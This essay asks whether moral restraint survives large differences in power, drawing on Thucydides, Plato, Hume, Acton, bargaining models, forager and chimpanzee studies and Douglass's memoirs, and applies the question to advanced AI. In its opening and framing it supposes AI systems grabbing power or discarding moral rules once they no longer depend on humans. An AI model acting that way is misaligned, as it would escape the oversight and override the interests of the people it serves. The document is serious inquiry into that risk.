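# Do moral constraints survive large differences in power? The human record and what it implies for advanced AI

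## The question and where it came from

Most people follow rules against killing, stealing and lying most of the time, and many keep following them even when they would gain by breaking them. Philosophers, historians and psychologists have long asked how much this depends on the other side's ability to retaliate. They have also asked how people treat those who cannot resist, and what, if anything, people owe to those who cannot. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question. Some expect AI systems to become far more capable than people, and they look to human morality for hints about how such systems might behave.

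People mostly don't work out afresh, on each occasion, whether stealing would benefit them. This is a little odd, because natural selection favours traits for their results, and people learn in much the same way, by repeating what worked. Scientific American's *Why We Love Moral Rigidity* describes how most people hold to a rule such as the one against killing even when sacrificing one person would save five, and points to research in which people put more trust in those who stick to simple principles. That may explain part of the oddity, since a reputation for keeping rules attracts partners, but such a reputation is worth most to someone who needs other people.

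Developers train AI systems on results too, so the human case looks like a precedent. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, observes that people follow accepted moral rules more than self-interest would predict. She attributes this moral sense to evolution and allows that AI systems might acquire one, but doubts that they would keep it if developers used the same norms to hold them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophic grab for power by AI systems has to show that they will lack such scruples, though he does not conclude that they will have them. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*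 (2022), uses the same history to draw a contrast, since evolution often selected humans directly for seeking power and AI systems will not share that past.

The bank example doesn't show whether moral scruples would form or survive in someone permanently more powerful than everyone he might rob. Thorstad learned his scruples among people about as strong as he is, in a country with police and courts. He can stipulate that nobody would catch him this once, but he would still have had that upbringing and would still be an ordinary citizen the next day.

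### Two kinds of restraint

A *moral constraint* is a rule against a kind of act, such as killing, theft or deceit, that a person keeps even when breaking it would benefit them. *Rough equals* are parties each able to seriously harm the other, alone or with allies. A *power asymmetry* exists when one party can harm or override another with little loss or risk to itself.

Greater ability does not always bring that kind of safety. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) defines capability asymmetry as an AI being far more capable than humans, and treats the AI's reliance on humans as a further variable. *Dependence* is the stronger party's need for the weaker party's labour, loyalty or goodwill. The paper names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: systems that can do all the work humans do, and robots that close the supply chain. A party's *outside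 option* is what it gets without an agreement, for example by fighting or leaving.

Two neighbours, Ruth and Tom, have unlocked garden sheds, and in twenty years neither has taken anything from the other. Ruth leaves Tom's tools alone because he would notice, confront her and tell the whole street. Her restraint is *enforced*, meaning that it lasts only while others can punish, resist or withdraw cooperation. Tom's restraint is *internalised*, meaning that it persists when nobody can punish a breach. He leaves Ruth's tools alone because they are hers. Someone watching the sheds would see the same behaviour from both neighbours, and Ruth herself may not know which reason restrains her.

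Now suppose that Tom grows old and confused, has no family, and cannot remember what he owns. Ruth's reason has gone, because she no longer faces *accountability*, the prospect that others will observe, judge and sanction one's conduct. Tom's reason would have remained if Ruth had declined instead. The two cases differ only once equality is lost, and for most people, with most of their acquaintances, that never happens.

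Tom's kind of restraint can also fail, in another way. He would never rob a neighbour, but he might clear away the belongings of people camping in the wood behind his house without a qualm if he does not think the rule against theft protects them. The *scope* of a rule is the set of beings people think it protects. When the scope shrinks, someone can still sincerely believe that theft is wrong while taking what he likes from those it no longer covers.

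### From Melos to Acton

Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War, gave the oldest of the standard statements. In 416 BC Athens sent an expedition to Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised and that refused to join the Athenian empire. Thucydides counts 1,600 Athenian heavy infantry, 320 archers and about 1,500 allied infantry (Richard Crawley's translation, hosted by Fordham University). Before attacking, the generals sent envoys. Thucydides usually wrote out opposing speeches, but, as Phantis' *Melian dialogue* points out, he wrote these talks like a play, with the two sides speaking in turn.

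The envoys declined to argue that Athens had any right to its empire. Right, they said, "is only in question between equals in power", and the weak have to put up with what the strong can do. Another translation, in *Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, is more exact about the condition, making justice depend on "the equality of power to compel". The envoys also called it a law of nature that gods and men rule wherever they can, and said the Melians would do the same with the same power. This is a universal claim about what the strong *will do*. The dialogue is weak evidence for it, because the envoys wanted a surrender and Thucydides probably composed much of the wording himself.

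The Melians, forbidden to talk about justice, argued from interest. They said that letting anyone in danger appeal to fairness protected everybody, including Athens if it ever fell. In modern terms, they were proposing a form of enforced restraint in which the strong are fair now because they may be weak later. The Athenians answered that they would take the risk, and that their subjects would put any forbearance down to fear. Melos refused terms, held out into the following winter and then surrendered. The Athenians killed all the grown men they took, sold the women and children into slavery, and later settled five hundred colonists there. At the outset, though, their envoys had offered Melos a tributary alliance and said openly that Athens would gain by not destroying it.

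Some forty years later Plato, in *The Republic*, gave a similar thought to Glaucon, a young man who presses Socrates to defend justice. Glaucon reports a view that the best thing is to do wrong unpunished and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. On this view, people who can't do the one or avoid the other agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call the agreement justice. Anyone strong enough to refuse the agreement would be mad to accept it. Glaucon then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. He says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would act the same way.

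Glaucon, too, is describing what people will do, though he adds that he does not hold the view himself and wants Socrates to refute it. He says "let us watch and see", but the experiment is imaginary, so its result is whatever the listener finds plausible. The ring also gives its owner secrecy, whereas the Athenians acted openly and relied on the strength of their fleet. Either secrecy or strength can let a person escape accountability, but the two may not affect conduct equally.

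Glaucon's brother Adeimantus then says that most people who condemn injustice do so from weakness and become unjust as soon as they get the power. He exempts the few whom something divine has inspired with a hatred of injustice, or who have attained knowledge. He tells Socrates in *The Republic* that if teachers had praised justice for its own sake from the beginning, each person "would have been his own watchman". Adeimantus treats this internalised restraint as something that education could make more common.

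The Scottish philosopher David Hume moved the question from how the powerful behave to what they owe. In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice, by which he mostly means respect for property and promises, has authority only because it is useful. People don't need it when goods are unlimited, and it lapses when a city is starving. He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Humans would owe them "gentle usage" under the laws of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing without human permission, and only compassion and kindness would limit what humans did to them.

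So Hume thinks the strong owe the weak kindness but do not owe them rights. In the next paragraph he turns to what the strong have actually done. He writes that Europeans' superority over the peoples he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to them, and they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans had misjudged the gap. Either way, kindness should still have restrained them after justice lapsed, and in his own example it did not. He finds a happier case in relations between the sexes. Men acting together have the force to keep women in subjection, but women can commonly break up the men's confederacy because individual men are attached to them.

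Hume also explains how rules come to cover more people. They begin inside the family, spread to a society of several families, and spread again when separate societies find it convenient to deal with one another. He thought history showed this expansion. But on his account mutual advantage drives each step, so the rules need never extend to anyone who has nothing to offer and cannot resist.

The most famous sentence on the subject comes from a quarrel over a book review. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and historian, edited the *English Historical Review* and had written a history of the papacy. Lord Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, reviewed two volumes of it severely. In his covering letter, he called the review "the work of an enemy" (Acton 1907, in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*). Creighton still printed it (*Power and corruption*, First Things) but objected in private. Acton replied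 on 5 April 1887, and editors first published extracts from his reply twenty years later, after both men had died.

In *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton and Creighton dispute how a historian should judge the popes who set up and ran the Inquisition. Acton accused Creighton of presuming that popes and kings, unlike other men, did no wrong. He wrote that any presumption should run against holders of power and grow with their power, because the historian's verdict has to make up for the missing legal one. He continued, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Of the four writers, Acton says most plainly that the strong owe what everyone owes, and he would have hanged monarchs who ordered murders higher than a common assassin. His claim about how the strong behave is a tendency, which he supports with a list of names from Luther to Louis XIV but no comparison group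 of obscure people.

Herbert Butterfield, in a text available on Eliohs, an online library of historiography, noticed a difficulty with Acton's dictum that power corrupts. Acton used it only to condemn the corrupted man, but it could as easily "excuse and explain" him.

Creighton's reply, sent four days after Acton's letter, is less well known but nearly as useful here. He conceded a good deal, but asked whether tolerance is a moral virtue in the person who has it or merely the recognition of "an equilibrium of parties", and he suspected the latter. He said he was not quite sure how certain liberals he knew would deal with him if they were in a majority.

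### Four meanings of "power corrupts"

People now use Acton's phrase to make at least four different claims, and Acton himself mixed several of them together. He wrote that great men are almost always bad even when they have only influence, that authority corrupts them further, and that they escape the law.

The literal claim is that power changes people. A decent person takes office and leaves with wants and beliefs he did not have before. In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests some ways this could happen: the people around a powerful person want favours and shade the truth, and comfort makes some choices harder than they used to be.

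Alternatively, power may reveal wishes that people already had but lacked the opportunity to act on. Adeimantus says this of the man who condemns injustice only while he is weak.

Another explanation is a *selection effect*, in which the powerful behave badly because people inclined to behave badly are more likely to gain power, not because power changes them. David Henderson, writing at Econlib (2013), connects Acton's remark about great men with Friedrich Hayek's chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top" and argues that high office appeals most to people who want to get away with bad things. Cotra leans this way too. She thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange collapsed, was much the same man before and after he made his billions. She also points out that good people should avoid power if it corrupts, but should compete for it if the corrupt seek it out.

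One of her commenters replied that selection can work on a single person's uncertainty about himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he would turn out evil with power, and suppose the evil version of him is more likely to win it. Then if he does win power, the chance that he is evil may be 30 to 50 per cent. (The evil version must be roughly four to nine times as likely to succeed to produce those figures.) So even on the selection reading, a well-meaning person may have reason to hold back.

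Finally, people may have behaved well only because they were made to, and power removes that enforcement. This explanation doesn't require anyone to change or to be unusually bad. It is Glaucon's view, and Acton's phrase about "the want of legal responsibility" points to it.

Some kinds of evidence could separate these claims. If power is assigned by lot and conduct still worsens, the selection of ambitious people can't fully explain the change. Inheritance might also remove selection, though less completely. One of Henderson's readers proposed hereditary monarchy for this reason, and another answered that murder and rebellion had regularly interrupted the succession. To detect real change in people, a researcher would follow them before, during and after their time in power and see whether any change lasts. To test for missing restraints, the researcher would vary the oversight while keeping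 the people and the office the same. If conduct worsens soon after the overseers leave and recovers when they return, enforcement accounted for much of the earlier restraint.

The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that power reveals what people are like and that it removes what held them back. In both, the person stays the same, and the disagreement is over how many people had internalised the rule to begin with. In Glaucon's story nobody had, while Adeimantus allows a few. Evidence of character from before someone gained power would help here. If his earlier conduct when nobody was looking predicts what he does with power, then people differ in a way that Glaucon denied. Another possibility lies between change and revelation. Evolution may have left people with a taste for exploiting high status that stays dormant until they have some, so a reformer can be sincere on the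 way up and later find that he enjoys exploiting his position. Whether to call that a change or a revelation is partly a choice of words, and measuring his intentions beforehand would not have detected it.

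## Why rules should hold between equals and weaken between unequals

Glaucon's story, in which people agree to be just because none of them can safely be unjust, is a bargaining theory without numbers. Game theorists have since added the numbers, so we can calculate how quickly an agreement should worsen for the weaker side as the gap in strength grows. Evolutionary theorists have asked what feelings about theft, fairness and violence natural selection would produce in a species whose members mostly dealt with rough equals. The two groups largely agree, but they differ about a person who has great power now and inherited feelings that evolved among people who had little.

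### Dividing a hundred

Suppose two parties can agree on how to divide 100 hectares of grazing land, or fight over it. If they fight, the stronger party wins all 100 hectares with probability p, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 hectares whoever wins. Fighting is each party's outside option, worth an average of 100p − 10 hectares to the stronger and 100(1 − p) − 10 to the weaker. These always add up to 80, so settling leaves the parties 20 hectares better off in total.

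In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a saving. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. Nash showed that only this rule meets a short set of conditions, including that nothing is wasted and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. When both sides care only about getting as much land as they can, each receives its outside option plus half the saving.

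If two sides fight over a prize worth 100, at a cost of 10 each, and each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to gain 40. Settling peacefully saves each side the 10, so they get 50 each. If the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 85 from fighting and the weaker side expects −5, so adding the 10 each saves gives them 95 and 5. As long as fighting costs both sides the same, each side's share of the peaceful settlement matches its chance of winning.

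The weaker side may not get even the 5, because a side that expects −5 from a fight would do better to hand over everything. With these costs, fighting is worse for the weaker side than surrendering whenever p is above 0.9. It then gets the 5 only if it can convince the stronger side that it would fight anyway.

The table keeps the weaker side's cost at 10 and lets fighting become cheaper for the stronger.

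| Chance that the stronger wins | Stronger side's cost of fighting | Stronger expects from a fight | Weaker expects from a fight | Nash split | Most the stronger could gain from any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50/50 | 60 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 70/30 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 85 | −5 | 95/5 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 93 | −5 | 99/1 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 95 | −5 | 100/0 | 5 |

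The last column matters most for the question of moral rules. The stronger side would get 100 if the weaker surrendered completely, so the most it can gain by agreeing instead of fighting is 100 minus what it expects from a fight. That maximum is 60 between equals, but only 1 for a party that wins 99 times in 100 and suffers no damage from fighting. Such a party has hardly any reason to negotiate, keep a promise, or even find out what the other side wants.

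The example leaves out the weaker party's usefulness. Suppose its willing work would add another 40, which a fight would destroy. At p = 0.95 and equal costs, there are now 140 to divide, the outside options are still 85 and −5, and settling saves 60. The stronger side gets 115 and the weaker side 25. The weaker side gains 20 from being needed, four times the 5 it got from its chance of winning. But if the stronger side can easily get the same work by force, the extra 40 becomes part of what it can expect without an agreement, and the weaker side's share drops back to about 5.

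It also assumes the contest happens only once. If power may change hands, as the Melians warned, the stronger party has some reason to hold back, unless it is sure of staying stronger. That reason grows with how likely it thinks a reversal is and how much it cares about the distant future.

### Morality as a bargain

Some philosophers think morality is a bargain of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of them, Jan Narveson, who gave two reasons for accepting moral rules: "we are vulnerable to the depredations of others" and we can all gain from cooperating. Neither reason applies to a party that nobody can hurt and that needs nobody's help.

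The most careful version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier would not have called the 95/5 split moral. He held that parties who want to cooperate must first give up anything they gain by leaving the other worse off than if they had never met. He called this condition the Lockean proviso. Under it, a threat to win a fight can't increase anyone's share. He gave a practical reason in a story about masters who free their slaves. The masters expect the freed slaves to keep serving willingly in return for better treatment, which would save everyone the cost of whips and overseers. But the freed slaves see no reason to serve, because they had accepted those terms only because of the whips.

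The proviso protects only people with whom someone has a reason to cooperate, and Gauthier said so openly. Animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality that depends on mutual benefit. Others may treat them well out of fondness, but the agreement gives them no claim to that treatment. They are in the same position as Hume's imaginary race of weak but rational creatures.

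In *A challenge to contractarianism*, Eggers calls it a misunderstanding to think that infants and animals are excluded just because they can't consent, since the agreement is purely hypothetical for Gauthier and other modern contractarians. But a hypothetical agreement doesn't remove the problem of unequal strength, because what a vastly stronger party would rationally agree to still depends on what it would get in return.

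Mutual advantage can sometimes protect the helpless indirectly. If able people refuse to deal with anyone who neglects a disabled neighbour, each of them has a self-interested reason to look after him. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* draws on a proof in Peter Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* that a morality of mutual advantage can protect vulnerable people, but accepts that it isn't guaranteed to. This indirect protection requires many strong parties who depend on one another, and a single dominant party has no peers who could refuse to deal with it.

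In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the British political philosopher Brian Barry objected to the mutual-advantage view because it lets justice lapse when one side becomes helpless, which he thought was exactly when people most need it. He argued that just rules are those that people, strong or weak, could reasonably accept from an impartial standpoint. Martha Nussbaum made a related case in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) for people with disabilities, the citizens of poor countries and animals. She based their claims on dignity and on what each needs for a decent life, and argued that people live together out of compassion and a love of justice as well as for advantage.

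Barry's account of what the strong owe is far more convincing than Gauthier's, since few people believe that a baby's rights depend on what the baby can offer. But someone can fully accept Barry's account of what the strong owe and still expect them to take what they like. The Athenians may have wronged the Melians and still acted as anyone could have predicted. Barry's theory affects conduct only to the extent that powerful people believe it, or something like it, and act on that belief.

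Nussbaum's argument depends on an empirical claim about motives, that compassion and the love of justice move people even when they have nothing to gain. They certainly do sometimes. Only evidence about conduct can show how often they move people with a great deal of power, and whether they still do when acting on them means giving up a lot.

### The band against the bully

Most people grow up with rules that nobody negotiated. Binmore, in *Bargaining and fairness*, suggests that the sense of fairness grew out of sharing food. Animals that share are in effect insuring one another against hunger, so they behave as if they had struck a bargain. This insurance suits animals that might each be the hungry one next week, but an animal certain of its own supply would have no use for it.

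Nomadic foragers live as equals even though individual humans differ a good deal in size and aggression. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that followers in these societies deliberately dominate their leaders, guided by a shared dislike of bossiness. He drew on reports from 48 societies, whose methods of controlling leaders ranged from gossip and ridicule to disobedience and killing. In a later essay, *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, he added that humans are as inclined to rank and rivalry as chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos, and that foragers look unambitious only because the people at the bottom are firmly in control.

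Other apes also gang up on bullies, but in small coalitions. Boehm thinks two developments let whole human bands do it. One was weapons, since a man with a spear can kill a stronger man from a distance. The other was language. Much bullying and cheating happens out of sight, so victims need to be able to report it and the others need to be able to judge the reports. The band also has to be nearly unanimous, because if a bare majority punished someone, his friends would defend him and the quarrel could split the group.

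Boehm guesses that bullying was the first offence people treated as a wrong. In his reconstruction, ancestral apes took no joint action against theft, deceit or rape, but subordinates did combine against those who dominated them. He thinks human bands made rules against bullying first, then turned the same methods on lying, cheating and theft. If he is right, the oldest moral rule restrained the strong, and it held because even the strongest man in the band was weaker than everyone else together.

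Boehm presents this account as a hypothesis, reconstructed from living foragers and apes. Other researchers doubt that early human societies were as uniformly equal as he supposes. His account also applies only within the band. No larger coalition existed to restrain a band when it met a weaker one. Foragers also suppressed the wish to dominate without getting rid of it, so a man who found a way to break up the coalition against him, for instance by giving some of its members a share, would probably act on that wish.

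### Choosing whom to deal with

People can also restrain one another by walking away. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) contrasts two ways cooperation could have evolved. In models of *partner control*, each individual is stuck with its partner and answers cheating with cheating. In models of *partner choice*, it leaves and finds a better partner. The paper's example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating their mucus instead. A cheated fish goes to another cleaner, so the cheater loses a client even if that client doesn't care about punishing it.

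Foragers do much the same. Baumard and colleagues quote a description of the Chenchu of India, among whom a man who made himself unbearable could move to another group. But he usually had only two or three to choose from, and if he became notorious he might find none that would keep him for long. Baumard and colleagues argue that over many generations this favoured people who were fair by disposition, because those who offered too little found no partners and those who offered too much were exploited.

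In the simplest case, fair should mean equal because people have other offers. Someone who rejects a bad share and is as likely to be the divider next time as the receiver can expect about half on average, and so has no reason to accept less. Experimenters who let people compete for partners had often found them much too generous or much too selfish. In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove, André and Baumard (2015) argue from their own experiment and simulations that accounting for people's outside options resolves this puzzle.

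Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, then asked what happens when partners contribute unequally. They simulated 500 individuals, some of whom produced twice as much as others. Individuals met in pairs, and the computer picked one of them to propose how to divide what they would produce together. The other could accept or look for another partner. At the start, individuals offered nothing and accepted any offer. Those who gathered more resources left more offspring.

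When new partners were easy to find, shares evolved to match contributions. Equals split evenly, while less productive individuals gave a more productive partner 66 per cent and received 33 per cent when the partner did the dividing. When finding a partner took a long time, offers stayed very low for thousands of generations, and whoever divided the product kept most of it, regardless of who had produced it.

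In these models, contribution earns a fair share only when the contributor can leave. A party that no one else will take in, or that can't get away, receives roughly what the other chooses to give. Something similar happens among insects, which have no moral rules. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* describes field experiments on wasps whose subordinate females forage for a nest that others dominate. When the researchers removed 34 nests and released one subordinate from each, 17 of the 34 wasps joined or founded another group. Subordinates that were given more outside options did less work in their current nests.

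Guala (2013) argues in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms* that Baumard and colleagues have described only a special case. Their theory fits small foraging societies and large modern democracies, but not the steep hierarchies that came between them. He proposes bargaining power as the more general explanation, with fair norms arising when power happens to be even. Defenders of partner choice can answer that evolved intuitions reflect long-run conditions and don't follow every change in supply and demand. That is plausible for what people *feel* is fair, but it doesn't explain why the norms they lived under in those hierarchies were so unequal.

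### When nobody can hit back

The anthropologist Laura Betzig studied rulers of that kind. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), she reasoned that if natural selection shaped human ambitions, men with unchecked power would use it to have more wives and children than anyone else. She compared 104 societies and found that where rulers could kill their subjects with impunity, powerful men also kept the most women. In later work on the first civilisations, including Egypt, China and the Inca empire, she described rulers who kept hundreds of women. Her subject is relevant to evolutionary accounts of corruption such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

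Despotism and large harems both occur in populous farming societies with storable wealth, so her correlation can't show that impunity alone produced the harems. Court chroniclers also had reasons to exaggerate. But the contrast with foragers is large and in the direction Boehm and Guala would both expect. A peasant in the Nile valley had nowhere to go and no practical way to unite with others against the king.

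Violence between groups offers a cleaner comparison, because often no ruler, law or shared custom complicates it. Chimpanzees defend territories and sometimes kill their neighbours. The primatologist Richard Wrangham explains this with the *imbalance-of-power hypothesis*. In *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, Wrangham and Glowacki (2012) argue that selection should favour killing members of other groups when groups both compete for territory and keep splitting into parties of varying size, so that a large party sometimes meets a lone neighbour. Killing then carries little risk for the attackers and leaves the rival group with fewer members to defend its land.

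Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) compiled the largest dataset in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies Than Human Impacts*, pooling five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 observed, 41 inferred from strong evidence and 53 suspected. Of the 99 observed or inferred killings, 62 had victims from another community, even though chimpanzees live among their own community and rarely meet outsiders. In the 30 attacks between communities where the numbers on both sides were known, attackers outnumbered victims by a median of 8 to 1.

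A ratio of 8 to 1 would mean little if chimpanzees nearly always met in lopsided numbers. Wrangham and Glowacki provide part of the missing comparison by describing meetings between parties with several males each. The two sides scream, charge and retreat, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, and only occasionally touch. In most encounters, the two sides just hear each other and call, or one slips away. Killers have come out of their attacks with nothing worse than scratches, while their victims suffered broken bones, torn chests and castration. Wrangham and Glowacki found no sign that chimpanzees who joined in gained favour within their group or that those who stayed out suffered for it. A count of violent and non-violent meetings at every ratio would strengthen the case.

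Critics had blamed the killings on human interference, such as feeding the chimpanzees or cutting down their forest. Wilson and colleagues found that the number of males and the population density explained the killing rate better than human disturbance did. The community with the highest rate, Ngogo in Uganda, lived at a relatively undisturbed site and had never been fed. These results are somewhat fragile, because leaving out Ngogo or adding the suspected cases changes which factor stands out. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* describes a community in Gabon that had only seven or eight adult males and a low density, yet killed neighbours at a higher rate than any long-studied community except Ngogo.

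Killing seems to benefit the chimpanzees that do it. After the Ngogo chimpanzees killed a number of their neighbours, they took over more land, and *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression and territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees* reports that their females then had more offspring and more of the infants survived. Killing is rarer among western chimpanzees. One possible reason, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, is that chimpanzees travel in larger mixed parties where food is plentiful, so power is more evenly balanced when groups meet.

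The implications for people are less clear. Human foragers and chimpanzees kill members of other groups at similar rates, but as *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees in an open and dry landscape* points out, it is unknown whether the two species inherited this from a common ancestor or developed it separately. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Wilson and colleagues recorded only one suspected killing by bonobos. Humans can also make peace and form alliances with other groups, which Wrangham and Glowacki list among the important differences. Finally, chimpanzees have no rule against killing, so the data show what selection favours when an attack is safe and no rule forbids it, rather than whether power weakens a rule.

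The imbalances were also brief. A male in a party of nine could be caught alone a month later. Selection in those conditions would favour animals that could tell when an attack was safe, but it would not necessarily have prepared any animal for being permanently stronger than its neighbours.

### Why the strong might be kinder than this

Evolution may also explain why people rarely calculate before deciding not to steal. Among neighbours who can retaliate or leave, one misjudged theft could destroy years of goodwill, so a plain dislike of stealing serves people better than calculation. But this dislike doesn't switch off when the victim is helpless. It may persist long after it has stopped being useful, much as a taste for sugar that once helped people find ripe fruit now leads them to buy fizzy drinks. Baumard and colleagues note that fairness can lead people to give to those whose welfare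 doesn't matter to them, or even runs against their own interests. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank might be a feeling of this kind.

This is the most serious objection to the theory. If it is right, rules formed among equals could protect the weak by mistake. But feelings respond to cues, and relative strength may well be one of them. If human ancestors had useful partners in their own band and occasionally met outsiders they could harm safely, they probably evolved a reluctance to harm the partners and a readiness to notice the easy victims. A powerless stranger could then set off either response, and which one may depend on whether he seems more like a neighbour or an intruder. People also learn from results, so a ruler who takes things for ten years without suffering for it can lose the reluctance he began with.

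Parental care is an even clearer exception to the idea that restraint needs rough equality. A newborn can't retaliate, leave or find allies, and has nothing to trade. No conqueror has had as much power over his subjects as a parent has over a baby. Yet most parents don't exploit their children, and many would die for them.

The standard explanation is a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the reproductive success the relative gains, and c is the reproductive success the helper loses. For a parent and child r is one half, so selection favours an act that loses the parent 10 units if it gives the child more than 20. The child's weakness makes such acts common, because a little food or protection greatly helps someone who has none.

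Chimpanzee infants show how much hangs on r. They were the most frequent victims in the data of Wilson and colleagues, and females attacking without males killed only young infants. Mothers fight hard for their young against parties they have no hope of beating. So the same helplessness that draws care from a mother makes the infant an easy target for her neighbours. (The attackers sometimes took an infant and left the mother alive when they seemed able to kill her too, and the imbalance of power alone doesn't explain that.)

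Baumard and colleagues deny that parental feeling is moral in itself, since it favours one's own offspring at other people's expense. Still, it shows that evolution can produce restraint towards the powerless, and humans extend the feeling to others when they adopt unrelated children and keep pets. Wrangham and Glowacki mention that neighbouring bands of Andaman Islanders adopted one another's children in the nineteenth century. But parental care does not show that great power brings such feelings with it. They evolved because parents share genes with their children, and rulers are mostly unrelated to their subjects.

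### Testable predictions

Treaties, battles, and experiments that assign power at random provide some tests of these ideas. If the bargaining and evolutionary accounts are broadly right, the following should hold.

1. When the balance of power shifts, the stronger side's treatment of the weaker should worsen soon afterwards, even if everyone still professes the same rules. If treatment stays the same for generations while the gap grows, the restraint was probably internalised.
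2. Anything that lets weak people leave, find other partners or combine should improve how the strong treat them, without any change in what the strong believe. Cutting off escape or dividing them should do the reverse.
3. People whose willing cooperation the strong need should fare better than people who merely live on land the strong want. The advantage should shrink where the strong can force the same work cheaply.
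4. Officials' conduct should follow the amount of oversight they are under, in both directions.
5. At the same gap in strength, outsiders should suffer more than members of the group. If the gap alone explained abuse, membership would make no difference.
6. If fair feelings misfire in favour of the weak, people raised among equals who suddenly gain power should keep to the old rules at first and drift away from them over time. People raised to rule should start out less restrained.
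7. Weak parties who resemble children, or whom the strong have come to know and care for, should receive protection that their bargaining power can't explain.
8. The strong should seldom make large, lasting sacrifices for powerless strangers who have nothing to offer. Each well-documented case in which they did, with no hidden gain and no pressure from other strong parties, counts against bargaining as a complete explanation.

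## Testimony and case histories of people who gained unchecked power

Only a few historical cases let us compare the same people before and after they gained power, or in two places where they had different amounts of it. Nobody assigned power at random in the cases below, but in each one someone who was there wrote down what happened or later testified to it.

### A weaver becomes a slaveholder

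Frederick Douglass was about eight when he left a Maryland plantation to live in Baltimore with Hugh Auld and his wife Sophia. Sophia had earned her living as a weaver before she married and had never had a slave under her control. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845), Douglass recalls that he hardly knew how to behave with her. The crouching manner that other white people liked seemed to upset her, and she didn't think a slave rude for looking her in the face. She soon began teaching him to read.

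When Hugh Auld found out that his wife was teaching the young Frederick Douglass to read, he stopped the lessons. He told her that teaching a slave to read was unlawful and unsafe, and that it would make the boy useless to his master. Douglass writes that her angelic face then gave place to a demon's, and he blames the change on "the fatal poison of irresponsible power".

Douglass retold the story ten years later, in more detail and more generously, in *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855, on Project Gutenberg). Sophia Auld needed "some training, and some hardening" before she could treat him as a thing. He had leaned on her lap and played with her son Tommy, and she knew he was human. She first stopped the lessons in obedience to her husband, Hugh. Then she had to justify this to herself, and once she had begun, she had to keep defending it. She became angrier than Hugh about Douglass's reading,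 and would rush at Douglass to snatch a newspaper from him.

Sophia Auld had great power over Douglass from the day he arrived, and for a while she treated him well. Her conduct changed when her husband gave her an order, which he justified by citing money and safety, and her feelings changed afterwards. Her power meant that the boy couldn't punish her for obeying, but the pressure came from her husband, who had authority over her. "Irresponsible power" therefore isn't quite the right name for what Douglass describes. Her own feeling gave way, and to live with that, she had to narrow her moral rule until it no longer covered a child she had been fond of.

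This is one man's memory of his childhood, and he published it to help end slavery. The Anti-Slavery Office in Boston published the *Narrative* when some white listeners were claiming that he had made his story up, and describing her as an angel who became a demon suited the antislavery cause. The second version is more believable because Douglass added details that weaken this contrast. He says that his misery did not come from any marked cruelty, that his sullen looks had probably offended her, and that in his place she would have done as he did.

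Thomas Jefferson, who owned some six hundred people over his lifetime, described the dealings between master and slave as "a perpetual exercise of the most boisterous passions" in Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*. Children watched a parent rage at a slave, he wrote, and then treated smaller slaves the same way. He thought only a "prodigy" could grow up like this with his morals intact. The Virginians he described were harsh from childhood, whereas Sophia Auld, who gained power suddenly, started out kind and gradually became harsh, as one would expect if feelings formed among equals last for a while. Douglass also talked about slavery with the white boys in his street, some of whom were hungry enough to teach him spelling in exchange for a biscuit. He never met one who defended slavery, though none of them owned slaves.

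In criticizing slavery, Jefferson was writing against the interests of his own class. Monticello's *Notes on the State of Virginia* quotes his worry that his criticism would irritate Virginians and set them against emancipation. He also hoped that fear would help persuade them. He wrote that numbers alone made "an exchange of situation" between masters and slaves possible, and that he trembled for his country. The Melians had similarly warned the Athenians that they might one day lose their power. Jefferson believed that masters were already softening and would one day consent to emancipation. Instead, the number of slaves in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

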